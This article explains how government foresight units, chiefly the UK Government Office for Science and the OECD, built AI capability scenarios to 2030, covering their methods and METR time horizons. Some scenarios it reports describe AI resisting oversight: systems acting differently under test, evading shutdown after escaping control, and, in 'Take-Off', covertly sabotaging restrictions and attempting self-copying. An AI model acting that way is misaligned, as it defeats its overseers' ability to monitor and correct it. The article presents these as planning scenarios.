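# Government foresight units and their AI capability scenarios

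## What are government foresight units and scenarios?

Ministries have to plan for 2030 and beyond without knowing how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will be by then. A health ministry that sets the number of training places for radiologists this year cannot know how many scans software will be reading when those radiologists start work in the 2030s. Expert advice narrows the range only a little. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted AI researchers on behalf of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. Based on evidence up to October 2025, they could not rule out either that AI would plateau at roughly its level at the time or that it would broadly surpass human abilities by 2030.

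Some governments and international bodies give questions of this kind to a foresight unit, a public body or team that studies possible long-term futures to inform government decisions. Britain's team is part of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team trains and advises civil servants across departments, according to *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. It has also published two sets of AI scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit shares its AI work with the organisation's AI policy observatory. The OECD's *AI Futures* page describes the aim as helping governments with the challenges and benefits ahead.

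The American unit, the Strategic Futures Group, worked inside the intelligence services. It was the long-range forecasting arm of the National Intelligence Council, and its main job was to produce a *Global Trends* report every four years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. The series began in 1997 and each edition looks 15 to 20 years ahead, according to the opinion article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The last edition published was *Global Trends 2040*, in 2021.

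| Unit | Where it sits | Whom it serves | Main AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science futures team | Government Office for Science, UK | Civil servants in all departments | *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025); *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) |
| Strategic Foresight Unit | OECD, Paris | Member governments | *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) |
| European Union foresight services | European Commission and European Parliament | EU officials and legislators | Separate studies by several services |
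| Centre for Strategic Futures | Prime Minister's Office, Singapore | Singapore's public service | AI as a theme in general foresight work |
| Strategic Futures Group (until 2025) | National Intelligence Council, US | The president and senior officials | *Global Trends 2040* (2021), with AI among other technologies |

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test their plans, not as a prediction. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, often with a probability or a date. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's handbook for officials, explains that the two rest on different assumptions. Most forecasting models carry past trends forward. An analyst can vary an input such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model keeps one fixed view of how the whole system works and becomes less reliable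 the further ahead it forecasts. Scenario writers allow for changes in the system itself.

This rests on the difference between risk and deep uncertainty. A couple buying a house face both. The chance that the boiler fails within ten years is a risk, because records on thousands of boilers give a decent estimate and more records would improve it. The couple can buy insurance at a price that reflects that estimate. What the street will be like in 25 years, and whether either of them will still work nearby, is deeply uncertain. They cannot list all the ways it might turn out, let alone assign probabilities to them. They can still imagine a few quite different lives, such as one with a job abroad and another with an elderly parent in the spare room, and ask whether the house would suit each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty,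 which neither more data nor a calculation of probabilities will resolve.

Scenario work still involves forecasts. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated past trends to make their scenarios concrete, though they gave none of them a probability. Choosing the most extreme scenarios also involves judging what is likely. Even at the lowest capability score in the 2026 set from Britain's GO-Science, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was when the set was published. In the OECD's lowest scenario, progress largely halts. GO-Science had in effect forecast that AI would keep improving, and it states this openly among its key findings.

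### From Shell to government

Modern scenario planning comes largely from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In 1965 Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and, as Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios*, suited a world of "more of the same". Company studies of the year 2000 then pointed to abrupt price changes and a shift of power from oil buyers to oil sellers. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Pierre Wack and other Shell planners drew on the ideas of Herman Kahn, a former analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and on the expertise of Kahn's Hudson Institute. Shell tried scenarios in 1971 and recommended them to the whole group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. The magazine's introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell's managers for such a crisis, though not for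 its timing. Wack had run the programme and was not a neutral source, and Harvard Business Review (2013) later held that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Governments adopted the technique over the following decades. Singapore's defence ministry took it up in the late 1980s with Shell as its model, and the country's Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) still keeps scenario planning at the core of its toolkit, which CSF's *Our Approach* calls "Scenario Planning Plus".

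Shell's first scenarios did not help its managers make decisions. In France, Wack's team took two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, and combined the possible answers into four scenarios. These led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A later set for top management covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but the managers still could not act on it. Wack concluded that scenarios don't help anyone decide if they only put different numbers on a familiar unknown, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The better ones started from the interests of oil producers, consumers and companies, and separated what was still open from what was already bound to happen. Wack gave the example of a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges, where once the rain has fallen, it is certain that a flood will reach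 the cities downstream some days later.

### The vocabulary of the method

Foresight units call a factor a critical uncertainty if it matters greatly to the outcome and its course is highly uncertain. The number of 18-year-olds in 2030 matters to an education ministry but is not one, because those people are already teenagers. The Government Office for Science used six critical uncertainties in 2026: AI capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

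In a policy-off scenario, the government using the scenario is assumed to take no new action. This lets officials see what difference a new policy would make, which would be impossible if the scenario already contained a response. The assumption applies only to that government, so in the British scenarios the US and Chinese governments still act freely. A grim ending therefore describes what might happen if the government takes no new action, and is not a prediction that it will happen.

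Stress-testing, or wind-tunnelling, means checking how a policy would perform in each scenario. For example, a labour ministry might plan to retrain call-centre workers as bookkeepers. The plan may do well in a scenario where AI progress slows and badly in one where AI takes over bookkeeping too, and the ministry would want to know that before it signs contracts with colleges. In backcasting, officials choose a preferred future and work backwards to the steps that lead to it. The same ministry might start from a 2030 in which most displaced call-centre staff have found steady work, and ask which courses would have to open by 2028.

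### Describing how capable AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models have improved most in verifiable domains, which are fields such as coding and mathematics where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. This is because of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error from feedback. Developers can supply enormous amounts of reliable feedback when software can check the answers, but software cannot judge as reliably whether a minister's briefing is sound.

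METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw this unevenness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

METR is also the source of the measure that British and OECD scenario writers use to express progress in everyday units. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals first do the tasks, most of them in software, against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system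 then attempts each task several times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success, *p*, to the human time *t*. One way to write such a curve is

*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Take a system with a horizon of four hours and, for the sake of illustration, a *β* of 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task.

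The four hours are how long the task takes a person, not how long the system can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. When METR ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire. An official who has run a benefits scheme for ten years might do in one hour what takes the newcomer four.

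A four-hour horizon also does not mean that a manager can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). The same author reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, which would reduce four hours to between two and a half and six minutes. The measurements are also rough. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

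Scenario writers want the long-run trend, and such error bars matter less for it because it spans several orders of magnitude. The horizon of frontier models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that progress remained rapid and was getting harder to measure. But when Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. A scenario writer who extends a steady run of doublings to 2030 therefore cannot assume that each one takes the same effort.

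### Capability and its effects

A time horizon describes what a system can do under test. Determining how widely people use the system, and what then happens to jobs or security, requires separate evidence. A capability trajectory describes how far AI abilities have advanced by a given year, apart from their social effects. The four OECD scenarios are capability trajectories. Hobbs and colleagues varied the pace of progress, from stalling to accelerating, and described the resulting systems.

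Most official scenario sets combine AI capability with its effects. Only one of the six uncertainties in the British set concerns capability, and scenarios with similar capability can have very different effects. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028 and the systems of 2030 have much the same abilities. In "Slow Burn", security measures contain most harms and few people lose their jobs. In "Open Frontier", freely downloadable models come close to the best private ones, attackers outpace defenders and far more workers lose their jobs. Two further scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", share a higher level of capability but differ in whether humans stay involved in most tasks.

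It makes sense for scenarios to mix AI capabilities with their social effects, because a transport or education department needs to know what AI would mean for roads or schools and has little use for a list of abilities. But readers can then mistake assumptions about society for assumptions about technology. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) concedes that adoption generally rises with capability in its scenarios, and that the two could diverge if law, custom or restricted access held adoption back. If unemployment in 2030 turned out lower than in a scenario, that alone would not show that the scenario had overestimated AI, because it might have described the technology correctly but misjudged how employers would respond. An observer can check fairly directly, by contrast, whether AI writes nearly all code. GO-Science makes such checks easier by setting out its three capability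 trajectories in a separate annex, without the politics and economics included in the narratives.

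## How did the UK build its first AI scenarios?

GO-Science built the first British set of AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, because the UK was to host the AI Safety Summit that November. The summit was a meeting of governments and companies on the risks of frontier AI, and the team did its research between April and September so that the results could inform the talks. The set had no separate annex on capability.

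The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government for the scenarios and a companion paper on risks. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and officials from the Treasury and from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's scenarios, also took part. GO-Science warned that the experts had worked "swiftly", that it might have missed some evidence or points of view, and that parts of the scenarios could soon look dated.

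On 25 October 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. One of its annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), outlined the five scenarios, and in it the government promised a fuller report "shortly". That report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover, but the government published it only on 28 April 2025, 18 months after the annex.

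In June 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that it had developed the scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. GO-Science gave no reason in the report for the delay, and the UK government recorded only that it had added an annex. An annex in the 2026 edition of *AI 2030 Scenarios* refers to "the April 2024 report", but that date matches neither the cover nor the publication record. Each full narrative lists turning points in 2025, such as an "AI bust" that sets off a brief financial crisis, but a third of that year had passed by the time the public could read them.

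### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, a method that lists all combinations of outcomes and removes the inconsistent ones. The team first used desk research and workshops to draw up a list of 27 uncertainties (the table in the published PDF lists 29). These included the supply of computing power, public sentiment, the level of conflict in the world, and whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves. The team then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and global cooperation.

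For each of the five, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At one end of the access axis, a few large technology companies own the models and customers reach them through controlled interfaces. At the other end, start-ups and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and adapt, run capable AI on their own machines. GO-Science called this two-way split unrealistic but needed it to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Five axes with two outcomes each give

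2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁵ = 32

combinations. The next task was to remove the incoherent ones, so the team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four possible pairings of outcomes, which makes 40 pairings to judge.

One such judgement can remove a quarter of the combinations. If the team had decided that open access and safe AI could not coexist, three axes would still have been free to vary, so the ruling would have removed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations and left 24. If it had then ruled out open access together with high global cooperation, that would have removed only four more, because four of the eight combinations with that pairing had already gone, and 20 would have remained. With the right overlaps, four exclusions are enough to reduce the 32 combinations to exactly 13, the number GO-Science was left with.

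GO-Science did not publish the pairings it ruled out, so outsiders cannot check those judgements, each of which may have removed a quarter of the possible futures. It did publish the pairings that the experts found most coherent. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, because the largest companies can best afford the computing power and data. They also associated high capability with weaker safety, because safety tends to lag behind capability, and with low global cooperation, because countries might end up in an arms race. They expected low capability to go with open access, because open-source developers would have time to catch up, and also with weaker safety, because authorities would face many different systems.

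Experts then voted on the 13, which helped GO-Science choose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science sometimes chose diversity over the best fit. "AI Disappoints" combines the lowest capability with tightly controlled access and fairly good safety, the reverse of what the experts found most coherent for a low-capability world. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" puts the most capable systems in the hands of open-source developers, which also departs from the experts' usual pairing. These choices are legitimate in a set meant to stretch officials' thinking, but they mean that the five are not necessarily the most likely of the 32.

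Finally, GO-Science wrote the narratives and replaced the two-way split with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Open access | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

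### The five futures

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers make the breakthrough before the big companies do. Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and the developers look for designs that need less computing power. In the late 2020s they link several narrow systems into agents that can plan long tasks, learn new software and set their own sub-goals. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then malicious users have permanent access to the tools. Cyber-attacks hit public services, and by 2030 intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups developing bioweapons. Academics use the same agents to find new vaccines and energy-storage materials.

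The harm in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" comes mostly from systems that work as their operators expect. Shortages of good data and data-centre capacity lead developers to focus on specialised AI, which firms then use to replace staff in IT, accounting, taxis and freight. Robots and self-driving vehicles improve quickly. Productivity rises and prices fall, but unemployment and poverty increase, and people protest. A new class of "AI managers", who oversee and adjust the systems, does well.

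In the AI "Wild West" scenario, moderately capable systems come from many suppliers, including some in authoritarian states. Criminals clone voices to commit fraud, other countries steal trade secrets on a large scale, and the authorities struggle with the volume. Some programmers lose their jobs, though new digital businesses make up for part of the loss.

"Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" is the most prosperous of the five scenarios and potentially the most dangerous. A large company launches a service that it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks. Most people welcome AI assistants, some employers shorten the working week, and few jobs disappear on balance. But evaluators cannot tell whether the system behaves well generally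 or only when it recognises a test. Some of the experts consulted thought a catastrophic outcome implausible by 2030, while others found the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, AI in 2030 still makes factual errors, struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. Investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing, and most jobs change little.

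GO-Science also rated how widely different groups, such as start-ups and the public sector, would use AI in each scenario. It derived these ratings from the narratives rather than from a quantitative study, so they make the narratives more specific without adding evidence for them.

### What "higher capability" meant

The top of the 2023 capability axis was "Initial AGI", a system that could act without human input, including in the physical world, set its own goals, improve itself and connect to other new technologies. The bottom was gradual improvement in systems that respond to human prompts and work under human oversight.

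The scenarios started from AI with modest abilities. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had scored in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The UK government said that AutoGPT, a program that used GPT-4 to pursue a goal in steps, often got stuck in a loop. From that starting point, AGI by 2030 looked extreme but possible. GO-Science left superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at all cognitive tasks, out of the scenarios. It included superintelligence among ten "wildcards", radical events that it thought possible but unlikely by 2030 and that officials could use as shocks to test their plans. Another wildcard was a leak of the leading company's models.

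The definition put several abilities on one axis, though they may not arrive together. GO-Science defined only the two ends, so it's unclear what score an AI system should get if it can prove hard theorems but can't load a dishwasher. For example, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" describes mostly narrow systems but scores 4, one step below "Initial AGI", apparently because those systems are so good at particular jobs and can control robots and vehicles. The scores alone are too vague to check in 2030, so anyone assessing the scenarios then will have to compare the narratives with events.

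### Experts and forecasts

GO-Science asked its experts when an initial AGI might arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts rejected the idea entirely. GO-Science did not claim that the group was representative. Published surveys from 2011 to 2022 also differed, with the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranging from 2040 to 2068.

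Experts disagreed partly about what AGI would require. Some believed that more computing power and data would be enough to carry existing designs to AGI, while others believed that developers needed new designs and better hardware. Many of those who expected AGI soon also had a commercial interest in that view, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investors, and independent researchers generally could not inspect the models.

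The UK government paper explains why GO-Science did not rely on numerical forecasts. Forecasts require assumptions about the future and may leave out important factors, such as what developers could achieve by combining several AI systems, or how law and public acceptance might slow adoption. Forecasters often come from a narrow pool of expertise and have often over- or underestimated technological progress. Surveys of experts use different questions and definitions, and some have small samples or attract respondents with unusual views. GO-Science still saw some value in forecasting, which it considered stronger when combined with qualitative insight. It also called further improvement in frontier models over the next few years "almost certain", as long as developers could get the data, computing power, money and skills, but it gave the five scenarios no probabilities.

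Several of these criticisms also apply to the scenarios. GO-Science's experts were not a representative sample, they worked under time pressure, and their votes helped decide which futures officials would see. But the scenarios have a clear advantage over a single date, which would have hidden the disagreement between estimates that ranged from 2025 to never. The scenarios include both a system billed as AGI and a decade of disappointment.

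### The public workshops

GO-Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how members of the public would react. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended two workshops.

At the first workshop, held in person, participants discussed how much safety, capability, use and constraints on AI mattered to them. GO-Science had widened the access axis into "constraints" to give participants a chance to discuss laws and regulations. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, considered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each, and revisited their original priorities. At the second workshop, held online, they reviewed the main findings and discussed who should do what about them.

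Participants agreed that AI should be capable enough to be useful, but that safety measures should come before advances in capability. They held government and regulators responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs. Their main fears were mass unemployment, an unfair split of the gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and human contact. They found the benefits harder to picture, apart from medical progress, which some valued highly.

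Participants liked "AI Disappoints" best. One said that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Others would have accepted somewhat looser constraints in that future to get more out of the technology. Participants saw the job losses and backlash in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable, and some felt that "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had already begun. They disagreed about whether "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" was plausible, and it was perhaps the scenario they feared most openly.

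These results are weak evidence of what the British public thought. Thirty-two people are too few to represent a country, and GO-Science acknowledged that it would ideally have run a larger, slower exercise. All five scenarios also concentrated on risks, which skewed the discussion. Thinks told participants about this focus and reminded them during the session. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios don't fully explain their worry.

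### Writing the government out

GO-Science wrote all five scenarios "policy-off", meaning that they assume no new government policy. Officials can test a proposal, such as one for a new AI regulator, in each scenario by asking whether it would count as a success by 2030, who would gain or lose, and what the government would need to change now. A budget office makes a similar assumption when it projects the deficit under current tax law, even though parliament will probably change the law.

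The scenarios deliberately leave out new British regulation, so an obvious objection is that no such future will happen. GO-Science itself called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, although plausibility was one of its three principles for the scenarios. It had also complained that numerical forecasts might neglect legislation and regulation. The omission is defensible as long as readers treat the scenarios as a baseline.

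It is also hard to tell action from inaction in the scenarios. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", the AGI-like system passes agreed checks and guardrails. Elsewhere in the report, GO-Science says that government and leading companies agreed on these, so the scenario already includes some policy. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", other countries change their rules and British industries call for the same, but the British government cannot respond.

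Leaving out British policy probably distorts some parts of the scenarios more than others. GO-Science noted that British policymakers can only partly influence how capable AI becomes or which companies dominate the market, so the omission makes little difference there. It matters much more for unemployment, retraining and the use of AI in public services, where a government has many tools and would be under pressure to use them.

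### Why no scenario ends well

GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely favourable future. Most of the experts it spoke to believed that policymakers would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits, so a scenario without new policy should not turn out well. It also wanted the scenarios to make officials uncomfortable, because plans need to be tested against unfavourable conditions.

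The experts' view does not quite justify leaving out a better future. Things could go well without new British policy if, for instance, safety turned out to be technically easy or other countries regulated the developers effectively. GO-Science acknowledged that a better future was plausible, so leaving it out was a decision about what officials needed to practise on, and it affected what they could learn.

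Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, yet none of the five final scenarios scores above 3 for it. GO-Science then found that stronger international collaboration would help in every scenario and recommended it as a "low regret" step, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrives. That finding was almost inevitable, because in none of the scenarios do countries already cooperate well. The report also gives a better argument for the recommendation, which is that national rules do little about AI systems that cross borders freely.

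A set of only troubled futures can also make caution seem to have few drawbacks. A ministry testing a strict licensing scheme for new AI models would find, in each of the five scenarios, harms that the scheme might prevent. The scheme's drawbacks, such as a medicine that arrives three years late, would be easiest to see in a future where AI was mostly doing good. GO-Science did raise this trade-off in its findings, where it set the benefits of faster development against the time regulators need to keep up, but the scenarios give officials few ways to explore it.

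The lack of a full scenario with a good outcome most affects backcasting, which works backwards from a future that officials want. GO-Science recommended the technique and supplied a general vision of the benefits, including less paperwork in hospitals, teaching tailored to each pupil and faster drug design. But it did not score this vision or write a sequence of events leading up to it, though it had done both for its five scenarios. Officials who wanted to use backcasting first had to write the good scenario themselves.

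## What do the UK's 2026 scenarios say AI could do by 2030?

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026 as an update of the first British set. Officials using the first set had to write a good future themselves, but the new set includes one, with an economic boom, stable unemployment and AI that mostly does what its operators intend. In another of the five scenarios, an AI system with hidden goals controls critical systems, and the people in charge dismiss the warnings.

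The office wrote the report with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops. The outside reviewers and advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek, and Hamish Hobbs, the OECD scenarios' first-named author. Because Hobbs was involved in both, the British and OECD scenarios are not independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

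The Government Office for Science only partly reused its 2023 method, though it describes the method as the same. It kept the axes, the scores from 1 to 5 and the format of five narratives, but it rewrote the evidence and the stories, then tested them in expert workshops and peer review. Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations, twice as many as in 2023, but the office reports no new round of ruling out combinations or voting on the rest. Editorial judgement therefore probably had more influence than in 2023 on which futures officials would see.

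### Three capability trajectories

The five scenarios share three capability trajectories, which the office sets out in Annex A. In Trajectory 1, progress slows compared with current trends, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Trajectory 2, current trends continue, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Trajectory 3, progress accelerates sharply, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

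| Marker in 2030 | Trajectory 1: slowdown | Trajectory 2: continuation | Trajectory 3: take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Days of an experienced person's work, in fields such as coding | A month of such work or longer | Any length |
| Novel insight | Supports scientific advances but has few new ideas | Contributes several important insights to major advances | Compresses decades of breakthroughs into years |
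| Learning after deployment | Basic; retains few new skills | Improves through stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Learns continuously |
| AI research | Speeds it up without fully automating it | Automates a large share, with diminishing returns | Automates it, and each generation rapidly improves the next |
| Robots | Repetitive, precise tasks in factories | Some tasks around people, but rare outside industry | Complex tasks in changing surroundings, in many industries |

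Learning after deployment matters because much of a job depends on local knowledge. After a month, for example, a new benefits caseworker knows which letter always confuses claimants. According to the office, the models of early 2026 could learn such things only from material supplied with a request or from periodic retraining, which can make a model lose earlier abilities. In Trajectory 1, models are only a little better at learning after deployment by 2030.

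Whether Trajectory 2 turns into Trajectory 3 depends on the automation of AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build the next, and each round may be faster than the last. The office expects that AI systems will need to produce original ideas and do well at work that is hard to check automatically before they can fully automate research. In Trajectory 2, AI does much of the research, but computing power and good data run short. The office cites an estimate that public human-written text may run out before 2030, though artificial data and training by trial and error might make up for it. In Trajectory 3, these shortages do not slow the cycle.

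The markers for length of task are not an extension of METR's trend line. The office cites research that found the time horizon doubling about every seven months. A month of work is about 160 hours, so from the 12 hours of February 2026 the wait would be a little over two years:

160 / 12 ≈ 13.3 ≈ 2^3.7, and 3.7 × 7 months ≈ 26 months

At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028. The rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours implies a faster doubling, about every three months, which would move the date to early 2027. Yet Trajectory 2, in which trends merely continue, has month-long tasks as its marker for 2030. This is partly because Trajectory 2 sets a higher bar than a 50% success rate on software tasks: errors are rare, and AI can do most of what a remote worker does. The office warns that time horizons do not directly measure messier kinds of work, and it did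 not extrapolate from any single benchmark. Twelve hours is also already a day and a half of work, so models needed only another doubling or two to reach the "days" of Trajectory 1. The other markers will therefore be a better guide in 2030 to which trajectory came true.

### The five scenarios

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
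| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means systems well beyond those of 2026, because the scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that the office finds plausible for 2030. In both scenarios with that score, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and handles well-defined errands as well as a competent human assistant. For example, a minister's private office could ask it to arrange a regional visit, book the trains and draft the briefing. The minister would still want a skilled person to negotiate with the hospital unions, and staff would occasionally have to step in to correct the AI.

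The other axes also cover plausible ranges. Even at an adoption score of 1, AI is in wide use, and even at a security score of 5, some criminals still misuse it. A high score isn't always good. A 5 for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers, and a 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, which helps both customers and criminals.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power is short, existing designs reach their limits and developers lack good data for many kinds of specialised work. A market correction the same year ruins many start-ups and slows British growth without causing a recession. Legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility hold back adoption, and populist parties campaign against AI. Companies replace few people beyond the most junior staff, and some hire less. Hostile states use AI agents to chat persuasively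 with voters before elections, but cyber defences generally keep up with attacks.

"Open Frontier" has the same technology in a more dangerous world. Conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips, and businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models become the standard outside the US and Europe. Criminals remove the safeguards, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Those escapes fit poorly with a capability score of 1. Such systems could plausibly run a cyberattack lasting weeks, because cybersecurity is a verifiable domain. But surviving at large and growing stronger over time is a long, open-ended task, and AI in this trajectory is supposed to be weak at such tasks.

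In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker can, but law, custom and scarce computing power keep people in charge of reviewing its work, dealing with clients and setting strategy. Most firms use it to produce more rather than to cut staff drastically. Real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, and patients get AI-assisted diagnoses and personal care plans. But many workers lose skills and struggle when the systems fail, and safety improved only after dangerous incidents.

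In "Transformation Economy", the same abilities arrive in 2029, and employers use them to replace people. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Open-weight models trail the best private ones by about 18 months, whereas the office cites an estimate of about three months for the recent past. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, only half of the people replaced find new work, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Managers still approve the big decisions but overrule AI less and less.

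"Take-Off" begins when AI systems automate AI research. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government, which gets the best systems first. Its Five Eyes intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public some months after that. The leading system has developed goals in training that its developers did not intend and do not know about. It covertly sabotages work that could restrict it, and according to a leaked memo, it may have tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its reasoning has become too opaque to check. The people responsible carry on because they fear losing an arms race with China and because each incident looks isolated.

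### What the office assumes about the economy

The office compares AI adoption in three of the scenarios with the spread of earlier technologies. In "Slow Burn", firms take up AI about as fast as they took up electricity in the early 20th century, and only a small proportion have integrated it successfully by 2030. In "Open Frontier", AI spreads as the internet did in the early 21st century and reaches a sizeable minority of firms. In "Augmented Growth", it spreads as smartphones did in the 2010s, and around half of businesses adopt it. In "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", the pace has no precedent, and most businesses use AI by 2030. About one firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it.

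These comparisons are vivid but imprecise. The office gives no yearly figures for electricity, the internet or smartphones, so readers can't compare AI adoption with them year by year. Also, a person can buy a smartphone and use it the same day, whereas a law firm may have to reorganise its work before AI helps it much.

"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same capability score but opposite effects on growth. Suppose an accountancy firm employs 100 bookkeepers. In "Augmented Growth", it keeps most of them, takes on more clients and raises pay, and the bookkeepers spend more in local restaurants. In "Transformation Economy", it keeps 20 and pays an American company for AI that does the rest of the work. The 80 who leave have less to spend, and part of the firm's saving goes abroad. Across the economy, weaker demand cancels almost all of the growth that AI would otherwise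 have brought, and the profits that go overseas reduce growth further.

Unemployment is even higher in "Take-Off", yet the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom. The office assumes that rich asset owners keep demand up by buying luxury goods, and that companies invest heavily in AI infrastructure in Britain. Whether mass job losses come with a boom or a slump therefore depends on assumptions about who spends the gains and where. The office says that automation's effects on growth are uncertain and that further modelling is under way. Its only numerical estimate of growth is for "Augmented Growth", where the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

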